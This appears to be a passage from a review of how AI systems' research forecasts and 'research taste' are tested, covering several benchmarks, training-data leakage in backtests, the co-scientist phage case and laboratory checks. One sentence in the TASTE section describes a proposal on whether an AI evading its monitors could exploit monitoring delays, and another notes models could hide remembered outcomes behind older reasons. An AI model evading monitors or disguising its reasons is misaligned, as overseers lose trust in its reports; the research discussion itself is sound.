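### Forecasting what a field will publish

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark closest to the question of what scientists will take up next. It covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model uses earlier papers on the topic to propose five ideas. A search program then finds the ten papers most similar to each idea from roughly the next four months.

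A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then gives each paper three ratings from 0 to 3, for whether it addresses the same problem, uses the same method and carries out the specific idea. A paper counts as a match if the first two ratings add up to at least 5 and the third is at least 2. The hit rate is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas has a match.

Li, Tang and colleagues tried several ways of presenting the earlier papers. In the simplest, the model read up to 20 recent abstracts. In the most successful, it condensed up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and then forecast from that paragraph alone. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rate the breadth of 832 forecasts, from 0 for the most specific to 12 for the vaguest. GPT-4.1-mini had no access to later papers when rating them.

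| Model | Hit rate, abstracts | Hit rate, summary | Breadth, abstracts | Breadth, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 75.6% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 94.9% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 95.4% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 53.2% | not rated | not rated |

The 95% hit rate may reflect broad forecasts more than foresight. Two small, older models from Alibaba's Qwen family clearly beat GPT-4.1, which would be odd if the hit rate measured foresight alone. Forecasts rated most specific found a match 20.5% of the time, compared with 40.6% for those rated broadest. A forecast such as "Improve the robustness of language models" will match something every month, while one that names a method, a dataset and a failure to fix will usually match nothing.

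That difference matters more than it may seem, because one success in five is enough for a hit. If the five ideas succeeded independently, a match rate of 20.5% would give a hit rate of

$$1-(1-0.205)^5 = 0.68,$$

and a match rate of 40.6% would give 0.93. Breadth alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-4.1 and the Qwen2.5 models. It could also explain part of the benefit of summaries, which made every rated model's forecasts broader.

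Breadth may not fully explain the Qwen2.5 models' lead over GPT-4.1. The broad forecasts came mostly from the Qwen2.5 models, which may differ from GPT-4.1 in other ways, and the two groups have too few forecasts of similar breadth for a fair comparison. When Li, Tang and colleagues required the top rating for carrying out the specific idea, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19 to 16 percentage points. But this rating measures how well a paper fits the idea, and a paper can fit a vague idea perfectly. A better test would score specific and vague versions of the same forecast against the same papers.

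The matching of ideas to papers is also questionable. In an earlier version of the benchmark with a different judge, eight people labelled 340 pairs of ideas and papers. They agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, and by their labels only about 46% of the judge's matches were right. Li, Tang and colleagues caution that these people had much briefer instructions than the judge. All 21 forecasters in the main test are based on language models, and the benchmark has no score for a simple method, such as restating five recent papers, to serve as a base rate.

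*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Ai2's dataset of AI papers, compares model forecasts with a simple baseline. In one task, models received the few earlier papers that most influenced a future paper and had to write its title and abstract. A language model then scored the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search all the earlier literature, averaged 5.86. Submitting one of the influential papers scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10. The agent therefore closed about 27% of the gap between those two scores.

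Even this result came with a large hint, because the list of influential papers comes from the future paper. In one case, the list contained several papers on questions that language models can't answer and one on how models represent truth as a direction in their internal activity. The real paper looked for a direction that represents unanswerable questions. The agent proposed nearly the same thing and scored 9. Someone choosing a research topic has no such list, and the list is hard to predict. When Ajith and colleagues gave programs only the earlier literature and the names of the future paper's authors, 6–7% of the programs' top choices were among the influential papers.

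They also used simple methods, without a language model, to forecast how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change over a year. The best method explained 17% of the variation between topics. For pairs of topics, extending the existing trend in a straight line did best, explaining 19%. A language model that forecasts the growth of topics should have to do better than this straight-line forecast.

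Finally, they simulated a year of research by adding each generated paper to the literature that the programs used to generate the next one. The generated papers were less diverse than the real ones and became increasingly similar to earlier generated papers. An AI system that chose research directions from its own forecasts could narrow a field in the same way.

### Forecasting advances and experimental results

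Other benchmarks test whether models can predict a particular result, which is closer to predicting whether a direction is worth pursuing. The largest is CUSP, introduced by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. It has 17,429 questions based on 4,760 advances published in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. Depending on the question, the model must predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches will achieve it, predict when it will appear, or design a solution.

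For advances made after their training cutoffs, the six models did well only at choosing the right approach from four options. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, where chance is 25%. All six scored between 45% and 53% at predicting whether an advance would happen, where chance is 50%. When GPT-5.4 had to design a solution itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. Someone choosing a research direction usually has to think of the approach, which is much harder than recognising it in a list.

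The near-chance result should be interpreted carefully because CUSP pairs real advances with altered versions that did not happen. One real advance was a drug type that strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without increasing side effects. GPT-5.4 forecast that nobody would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that such a narrow result was unlikely by then. The forecast was wrong, but that reasoning would usually be right outside a benchmark built from published papers. GPT-5.4 also wrongly answered yes to a vaguer, altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief.

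The date forecasts have a similar problem. All the models expected advances later than they came, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. GPT-5.4 predicted the opioid result for November 2029, four years late. But CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 100 projects an even chance of taking one year or five, a benchmark that closed after two years would contain only the projects that took one year, and the forecaster would look too pessimistic. The models may be too pessimistic to some degree, but this test can't show how much.

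Wu, Lu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI. Using the same evidence, people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may not hold for current ones. The participants also took the test after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but people can remember a result without remembering where they read it, so prior exposure may have affected their scores, as it can a model's.

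Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave models a research goal and descriptions of two competing ideas, and asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. Models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when a program retrieved relevant papers for them. They took this as a sign that models need special training for the task, and built their own system.

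In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on most of the 11,488 pairs of ideas they had collected from public leaderboards for language processing. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose the better idea in both orders of presentation. Training raised the score of the best model, based on Qwen3-8B, from at most 25% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

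But Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within groups of years, so the training set contains ideas as recent as those in the test set. A model could learn from the training set which techniques dominated the leaderboards by, say, 2022, and use this to judge a test pair from 2019. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model's explanations described an idea as "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The 77.1% therefore measures how well a model fills gaps in a known history, which is easier than forecasting.

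Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, taken from papers from 2024 or later. The best trained models scored 46–49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. How good these scores are depends on how often a model picks the same idea in both orders. A model with no predictive ability that does so for a share $c$ of the pairs will be right on half of those, for a score of $c/2$. Mule and colleagues use 25% as chance, which is the score for independent coin flips ($c = 50\%$). But their trained models were consistent on more than 85% of pairs in the main test. If they were as consistent on the newer papers, their chance score would be about 43%, only slightly below the 46–49% they achieved.

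The evidence for real transfer is stronger on 1,750 pairs that Wen, Si and colleagues compiled independently. One of the trained models scored 67.5% on these, well above the 50% that even a perfectly consistent guesser would get. The two datasets share no ideas, but that doesn't establish that the test results came later than all the training data.

### Testing only on later outcomes

The simplest way to avoid training exposure is to test the model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff. Because stated cutoffs are unreliable, Paleka and colleagues point to the model's release date as a strict upper limit on the cutoff, provided the developer doesn't later change the model or its instructions. This prevents leakage through training but not through the other two routes.

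Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested three models on 827 questions that were settled after every model's cutoff. Less than 1% of the reasoning that drove the forecasts depended on information from after the forecast date when the models had no search, compared with 17–19% when they had date-filtered search. The same kind of leakage would affect a research benchmark that lets models search the live web.

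Newer models also shorten the usable test period. The PreScience test period began in October 2024, but three of the models Ajith and colleagues tested had later training cutoffs. Starting the test at the newest model's release leaves only a few months of outcomes. That may be enough to test forecasts about a busy machine learning topic, but not to find out whether a research direction succeeded.

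### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If too few outcomes fall after a model's training cutoff, a tester can compare its scores on outcomes from before and after the cutoff. A model that remembers outcomes should score higher on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can both suggest leakage where there is none and miss leakage that exists.

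One study scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five did clearly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half. Testers take this pattern as a sign of leakage, but here it arose because models know more about the world close to their cutoff, and that knowledge goes stale.

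Leakage can also be present when a model's score is the same before and after its cutoff. For example, the cases in the two rows below would both produce a Brier score of 0.20 on each side of the cutoff.

| Case | Score before the cutoff without memory | Gain from memory | Measured before | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leakage on harder questions | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

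Zhang and Stadie prove that, in general, the scores are compatible with any amount of leakage, from none to the largest possible, unless we assume how well the model would have done before the cutoff without leakage. They conclude that a score that stays flat across the cutoff is no evidence that the backtest is free of leakage.

This goes too far if the tester knows something about the questions. In the second row, the earlier questions have to be harder by exactly as much as memory helped. If the questions in both periods come from the same source and seem equally hard, such an exact match would be a coincidence, and models' better knowledge of earlier events makes it even less likely. A flat score is then evidence against a large leak, but not proof, because the tester can't judge from the scores alone whether the questions are equally hard.

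That judgment is often difficult for research benchmarks. On IdeaForecastBench, GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 74.4% in periods it might have seen in training and 72.8% in later ones. The difference of 1.6 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5, so memory could have added several points even if the periods were equally hard. The periods also differed in the number of papers available to read and to match. Qwen3.5-9B is the newest of the four models and so the most likely to have seen the later papers. Its low score is more reassuring, because it suggests that exposure gives no great advantage on this task.

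Scores on CUSP's yes-or-no questions also changed little across the cutoff, but for a different reason. GPT-5.4 scored about 50%, no better than chance, even on the 4,577 questions from before its cutoff. A model that remembered the papers should have done much better, so either GPT-5.4 didn't remember them or the questions didn't bring out what it remembered. A test can't detect exposure if exposed models score at chance on it. Scores were high enough to fall on the questions that asked models to choose between four approaches, and all four models with questions on both sides of the cutoff did worse after it, by 3 to 6 percentage points. The higher scores before the cutoff could come from memory of the papers or from better knowledge of the recent past.

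Scores can even rise after the cutoff. Gangloff had a language model judge which results mathematicians would single out, and compared its ratings with the results that authors chose to state in their introductions. The model's AUC was 0.027 higher on papers posted after its release than on papers from 2010–2018, and Gangloff concludes that the model did not rely on memory. But the AUC of a program that used measurable features of the theorems rose by 0.064, apparently because the older papers' files were less complete. The model's lead over this program therefore shrank from 0.148 to 0.112, as it would if memory had helped the model on the older papers. The program isn't a matched control, so the smaller lead doesn't show that the model relied on memory, but the rise in the model's AUC doesn't rule that out.

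### Estimating the leak and correcting the score

Zhang and Stadie propose estimating how much leakage improved a model's score and subtracting that improvement. One way is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. If the first model's Brier score is 0.05 better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones, and the second model's is 0.03 better on the same questions, the estimated effect of leakage is the difference, 0.02. Because lower Brier scores are better, the tester adds 0.02 to the first model's measured score.

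Another way to detect leakage is to look only at questions settled shortly before or after the training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually with time, but a model can't have memorized answers from after the cutoff, so a sudden increase in error at that point is a sign of leakage.

One experiment tested estimates of leakage by planting a leak. Two copies of a Qwen model were trained on the same text, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The estimates showed the planted leak at the right date and showed none in the clean copy.

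Partial memory of an outcome is enough to distort a score. If an event happens and a model without leakage would have given it a 40% chance, the squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, reduces the error to $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which removes three-quarters of it. The gain is largest where the forecast without leakage would have been furthest off. In research forecasting, these are the unexpected directions, so leakage could inflate a model's score most on the forecasts that would be most valuable if they were genuine.

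The corrections depend on a good control. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in a newer Qwen model when they compared it with GPT-5, which had a similar profile on clean questions. With the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimated leak rose to 0.055. The tests also miss small leaks. Four leading models showed no jump at their own cutoffs, but the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was between 0.05 and 0.11, and planting 64 documents per question had produced an effect of only 0.063. A separate comparison did find a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5.

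These questions come from prediction markets, where an outcome has a date. Research directions become public gradually, through talks, preprints and revisions, so a jump at the cutoff would be blurred and harder to find. Comparison with a clean model seems more promising for research, if a close enough match exists.

### Dating a model's reasons

Another option is to check the reasons a model gives for a forecast. Zhang and colleagues split each explanation into separate claims and search for the date each became public. They then measure each claim's influence, meaning how much adding it to the others changes the forecast on average. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims dated after the cutoff. If three claims move a forecast by 20, 10 and 10 points and only the first dates from after the cutoff, the rate is 50%.

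They also built a forecaster that discards such claims, searches again and bases its final answer on the claims that pass. The table shows the results on 1,942 questions settled before the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy here is 1 minus the Brier score.

| Model | Leakage, filtered search | Leakage, with claim checks | Accuracy, filtered search | Accuracy, with claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
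| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 84.2% | 83.9% |

The checks removed most of the leaked claims with little loss of accuracy. The leaked claims may not have helped much, or the models may still have remembered outcomes and given older facts as their reasons. The method can't distinguish these cases, because it dates only what a model writes down. A model that remembers that a technique succeeded can pass the checks by justifying its choice with papers that were public before the cutoff.

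This makes claim checks better at finding leaks from search, which tend to appear in the text, than at finding leaks from training. Claim checks could still be useful for research forecasts, because a reason such as "recent work has shown this scales" often has a source that can be dated.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The most direct remedy for training exposure is a model trained only on text from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie cite several attempts to train such models between 2021 and 2026.

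A date-limited model still depends on correct dates. If its training text includes a web page from 2017 that someone updated in 2023, it has the same leak as a date-filtered search. The tester still chooses the questions with hindsight. A good score shows that this model can forecast, but it doesn't show that a leading commercial model can. Zhang and Stadie point out that a model old enough to be free of leakage on every question would be too outdated to stand in for the one a tester wants to assess.

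Cost is a further obstacle. A benchmark with 12 monthly cutoffs, like IdeaForecastBench, would need 12 models to give each forecast the latest permitted knowledge. A single model trained only on data from before the first cutoff would be cheaper, but its training data would be almost a year out of date by the last. The tester could supply the newer papers, but the model might then forecast poorly only because it used them less well than a model trained on them would.

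## Tests against unpublished results, expert judgement and experiment

A tester can use an outcome that nobody has published or that doesn't exist yet, instead of working out what a model has already read. This removes most of the leaks described so far, but the question itself can still reveal the answer, and the samples are usually tiny.

### A puzzle with an unpublished answer

The best-known test of this kind involves Google's AI co-scientist, in which several agents built on the Gemini 2.0 language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system explained in two days how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked on this puzzle for about ten years.

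The puzzle concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail usually fits only one species or strain. Pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs sit in bacterial chromosomes and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own capsids but no tails, so they need a phage's tail to reach another cell. Yet Penadés's group had found one cf-PICI in seven species, which is hard to explain if each tail fits only one.

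The group published its answer in *Cell* in November 2025. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which species receives the DNA. The group calls this "tail piracy".

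The idea of testing the co-scientist on this puzzle came up by chance. Tiago Costa, who led the work with Penadés, had first asked the system how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from cell to cell. It gave five hypotheses that would have taken months to check, so the researchers decided to ask a question they had already answered in the laboratory (Levey, *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*).

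Penadés and his colleagues had kept the answer secret while they applied for a patent. When the system found it, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to the research, and Google said it had not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

Gottweis and colleagues say the system received one page of background and two published papers. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* describes the input as the research question, the introduction and the list of references. Levey's list of sources includes private documents submitted by hand, which may just be the page of background.

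The system returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICI capsids interact with the tails of a broad range of phages. Gottweis and colleagues say this "aligns precisely" with the unpublished finding.

### What the question gave away

One of the two papers supplied to the system was the group's own, from 2023. Its title says that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The system's input therefore included the fact that cf-PICIs take only tails from phages. Biologists had known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect, and the question stated that cf-PICIs occur in many species. Together these facts suggest that cf-PICIs use many kinds of tail, an inference much like Swanson's about fish oil.

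The wording of the question narrowed the search further. The researchers asked why cf-PICIs, but not other elements of the same general type, occur in so many species. This directs attention to the distinguishing feature of cf-PICIs, that they make their own capsids and need only a tail. A neutral question, such as how these elements move between bacteria, would have revealed less about the answer. The researchers had also found the puzzle and judged it worth solving beforehand, which is a large part of choosing a research direction.

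Penadés largely agrees, and in an interview rebroadcast as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, he calls this the perfect system to test because "everything was there" and somebody only had to make the connection. His group had missed the answer because it assumed that the particles leaving a burst cell were complete, with tails. When the particles failed to infect other bacteria, the researchers blamed the receiving strain and tried another.

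The co-scientist did not correct that assumption. It proposed that the capsids use different tails, but not that they leave the cell without one, which is the main novelty of the *Cell* paper. In a second round, the researchers asked how the particles would form, and Penadés called the reply "crap". "Aligns precisely" is therefore too strong, although the system did point to the two proteins that connect capsid and tail, which the group had found to be important.

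There is also evidence that the question did not make the answer obvious. Penadés says the group gave the same input to other language models and none found the answer. One model's answer was that cf-PICIs use a single kind of tail that works on several species, which is reasonable but would apply equally to related elements that haven't spread so widely. Another model found the group's preprint after it came out and still gave the wrong answer. To measure how much the input helped, the researchers could have run the co-scientist with and without the 2023 paper, and with a neutral question, and had people score the answers blind.

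One of the other four hypotheses was that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation. Neither Penadés nor Costa had considered this, and the group has begun to investigate it. Another was that the capsids might enter bacteria without a tail, which the group's experiments had already ruled out.

Penadés describes a second test with an unpublished answer, and the co-scientist failed it. The question was why plasmids, small DNA molecules that bacteria exchange, lack the short sequences that would let phages carry them. The group's answer is that moving too often would harm the plasmids. Like most of the literature, the system's hypotheses mostly treated plasmids as selfish elements that would spread if they could. Penadés thought these hypotheses were good, but they were wrong.

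With one success in two attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 1% to 99%. The system succeeded when the answer followed from published facts and failed when the answer went against the prevailing view, which suggests where such a system might be strong and weak. The success is also much better known. It appears in the *Nature* version of the paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), and in a companion article in *Cell*, whereas Penadés mentioned the failure near the end of a podcast.

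### Ratings by experts

Asking experts to rate suggestions is much faster than waiting for outcomes. Marwitz and colleagues did this on a small scale, interviewing materials scientists about concept pairs that the program had selected for each scientist. They report that some of the pairs were innovative and could inspire the scientists.

Gu and Krenn collected far more ratings in a later study, *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*. Their system, SciMuse, used a language model and a concept graph built from 58 million papers to write research ideas for particular scientists. More than 100 research group leaders, in fields from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting they found over 4,400 of these ideas. Gu and Krenn then used the ratings to test whether programs could predict which ideas a scientist would find interesting.

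These ratings have an advantage over a backtest of links, because an idea can score well even if nobody else is about to pursue it. But they measure a reader's first impression. A scientist may like an idea because it resembles something their own laboratory is already planning, or because they don't know that somebody has tried it. A program trained on the ratings learns what appeals to group leaders, which may differ from what would work. The ratings also need to be compared with the same scientists' ratings of random pairs of concepts from their own field, given without knowing the source. If the random pairs scored almost as well, the program's selection would account for little of its ideas' scores.

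The comparison behind the co-scientist's expert ratings was too small to establish much. Biomedical experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 research goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. Its ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 expected from random ranking, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 3.7. The experts also gave it the highest average scores for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues call these ratings subjective assessments, "not objective ground truth".

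Gottweis and colleagues also report that the co-scientist's hypotheses beat the best guesses of human experts on 15 goals. The ratings came from the system's own tournament, in which its agents compare hypotheses and the winners gain points, as in chess. The system's hypotheses may have scored higher because they were better, or only because they were written in a style that the judging agent rates highly. In the 2025 version, Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament rating is limited and call for more objective measures.

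### What happens when people carry the ideas out

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested how reliable first impressions of research ideas are. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, from 2024, researchers in language processing rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, giving them an average of about 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas.

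The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a model or an expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and described the results in a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap seen at the proposal stage, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. The evidence is stronger for the larger fall than for the reversal, which depends on comparing two groups of about 20 papers.

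Part of the fall could be regression to the mean. If the model's ideas first scored high partly by luck, a second set of reviews would have lowered their scores even without an experiment. But the model's ideas also led in novelty in the larger first study, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A more likely explanation is that readers can imagine a proposed method working before a paper reports whether it did. The ideas came from a 2024 model, and the gap may be different for current models.

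Random assignment is the main strength of this design. If the researchers had picked their own projects, they might have rejected the model's weakest ideas, which would have made its ideas look better overall. The main drawback is the time required. The 43 projects took at least 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, and tested only whether an idea produced a good short paper.

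### Laboratory tests

In biology, a laboratory can test a prediction directly. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three classes of drug, two of which reduced fibrosis in miniature livers grown from stem cells. Peltz had chosen two other targets with more support in the literature, and drugs against those did not work.

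The human comparison makes this test more informative than the phage case, but the numbers are very small. If two of the five approaches work, both would fall among the co-scientist's three suggestions 30% of the time by chance. Gottweis and colleagues also say that experts picked the three hypotheses to test from the system's top 15. One of the successful drugs, Vorinostat, was not entirely new to the field, since Peltz found two earlier studies that had tested it for liver fibrosis.

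*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system that predicts new relations between biomedical entities. The system uses a graph of 254,806 entities and about 7.1 million relations. Unlike the edges in most concept graphs, these relations have types, such as "affects the expression of". Each predicted relation gets a confidence score, intended as the probability that it is true.

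For genes connected with ageing, Hakken produced 1,543,297 hypotheses above its confidence threshold. An automatic filter kept those with a plausible mechanism, and biologists chose three they found interesting and relevant. An independent laboratory then tested those three.

| Prediction | Laboratory result |
|---|---|
| The gene TP53 affects the expression of BAMBI | Raising the level of the TP53 protein increased BAMBI expression |
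| RAF1 decreases the expression of TNF | A drug that inhibits RAF1 increased TNF expression |
| SOAT1 affects the activity of STAT3 | Stimulating SOAT1 had no visible effect on STAT3 |

Besold and colleagues count the first two as confirmed. The TP53 result fits the prediction, but the prediction was easy to satisfy. It did not specify a direction, so a decrease would have counted too, and the TP53 protein regulates many genes.

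The RAF1 result is less clear. If the drug reduced RAF1's activity, the rise in TNF supports the prediction. But Besold and colleagues also saw chemical signs that the drug had activated RAF1. In that case, TNF rose as RAF1 became more active, the opposite of what Hakken predicted. They conclude that the experiment confirmed "a functional relationship", a weaker claim that the result does support.

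Even if both confirmations are accepted, two out of three gives a 95% interval of 9% to 99% for the success rate. The result also reflects how the filter and the biologists selected hypotheses, since only one in half a million was tested. To check whether the confidence scores are accurate, a laboratory would have to test hypotheses drawn at random. If they are, about 72 to 88 of every 100 hypotheses with a confidence of 80% should turn out to be true.

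One advantage of the experiments over Hakken's backtests is a lower risk of leakage. The backtests used cutoffs of 1990, 2000 and 2010 and followed the literature for ten years after each. Hakken includes a language model released in 2024. Besold and colleagues gave it only sentences from before the cutoff and consider leakage very unlikely, though they can't exclude it. That seems too optimistic for the 1990 cutoff, because the model was probably trained on text about many of the discoveries of the following decade.

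However, the language model may not matter much to the score. In a separate test with a 2020 cutoff, an earlier version that used only the graph scored slightly higher on one combined measure of precision and recall, 78% to 74%. The two versions did about equally well when every type of relation counted the same.

The backtests also report recall rather than precision, because an unconfirmed prediction may be a discovery nobody has made yet. But a program that predicted every possible relation would have perfect recall. Besold and colleagues partly address this problem by shuffling the system's scores, which cut recall well below its original level, to about 24%.

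### Forecasts fixed in advance

Hakken predicts relations without giving a date by which they should appear in the literature, so a prediction that hasn't been confirmed can never be counted as wrong. A prospective test needs a frozen forecast with a deadline and a rule for what counts as a hit. Besold and colleagues have released a version of Hakken trained on public data, so anyone could use it to make such a forecast.

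Two forecasts described earlier come closer. Gu and Krenn's three-year forecast from January 2023 has reached its horizon, so the citations needed to score it now exist. The power-engineering forecast of December 2025 will reach the 24-month horizon used in its backtests at the end of 2027.

Freezing a forecast rules out training on the outcomes, but missing literature can still make old links count as hits. Much of the work that appears in the first months is also already under way at the cutoff. For example, if a forecast frozen in January 2025 had said that cf-PICIs use the tails of many phages, the group's preprint would have confirmed it in February, but the group had already made the discovery before the freeze. Scoring the first year separately would show how much of the success comes from such work.

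A published forecast can influence the outcome, because scientists may read the list and try the suggestions. To measure this influence, a tester could publish a random half of the list, keep the other half sealed, and compare how many pairs in each half became linked. The sealed half would also show how accurate the forecast was without that influence.

### What each design costs

The designs answer different questions, and the cheapest ones say the least about whether an idea is any good.

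| Design | What it can show that a backtest can't | Main remaining problem | Scale and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished result | A model can reach an answer it can't have read | The question or background may contain most of the answer | Two questions from Penadés's group; days to run, after years of laboratory work |
| Expert ratings | Scientists find an idea interesting, even if nobody is pursuing it | First impressions may not survive a trial | Over 4,400 ideas in Gu and Krenn's study; no wait for outcomes |
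| Carrying ideas out | An idea leads to good results | The outcome also depends on who does the work | 43 projects of more than 100 hours each |
| Laboratory test | A specific prediction is true | People choose which few predictions to test | Three hypotheses for Hakken |
| Frozen forecast | A ranking predicts outcomes that did not exist when it was made | It measures attention, and publication may affect it | Up to millions of pairs; a wait of two or three years |

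By a rough calculation, most of these tests are far too small to compare two systems. Suppose half of one system's suggestions succeed and a quarter of the other's do, which would be a large difference in practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 58 suggestions from each system.

Testing a frozen forecast on that many pairs takes almost no work beyond waiting, whereas carrying out 116 ideas at 100 hours each would take 11,600 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. A test on unpublished results could put the same questions to both systems, but it would need dozens of findings whose discoverers were willing to keep them secret until it ended.

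## How well AI systems judge alignment research proposals

AI companies want to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because AI increasingly speeds up its own development and new risks could appear faster than human researchers can deal with them. Some results are easy to check. Researchers can test a training method meant to make a model lie less by measuring how often the model lies before and after. Choices about what to work on are harder to evaluate because much alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can measure how much danger it prevented. A bad choice can waste months before anyone notices.

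Researchers call the ability to choose research directions well "research taste." To test it in AI models, they have used experts' preferences, citations, authors' own plans, reviewers' scores and the measured results of experiments as proxies for the right answer. How good the models look depends heavily on the proxy.

### Experts' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right for 60% of the 92 pairs. Other researchers would score an estimated 77% on the same measure.

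A model also wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues began with 93 projects that researchers had suggested for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated these projects and added some of their own, for a total of 45 questions. For each question, the model then wrote three proposals of 200–250 words. One proposal was to find out whether an AI system trying to get past its monitors would benefit from noticing side effects of monitoring, such as delays.

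Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, where chance agreement is 50%.

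| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not make the researchers agree more overall, but it seemed to make strong confidence a better sign that others would agree, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Recordings suggest why talking helped only sometimes. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a partner can easily correct. In another 23%, the two had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

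For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues used each proposal in at most ten pairs and kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. The 77% agreement therefore describes unusually clear cases. It is also a rough estimate, because the scores for the two proposals in a pair often came from different people. Where a single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

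The labels also come from few people. One researcher's preferences determined the right answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and two researchers' preferences determined it for 65. A model with good judgment could still score badly by disagreeing with these two.

### How much the 60% means

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, averaging 52%. The best of 19 people guessing at random on 92 pairs would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's top score alone is therefore weak evidence of judgment.

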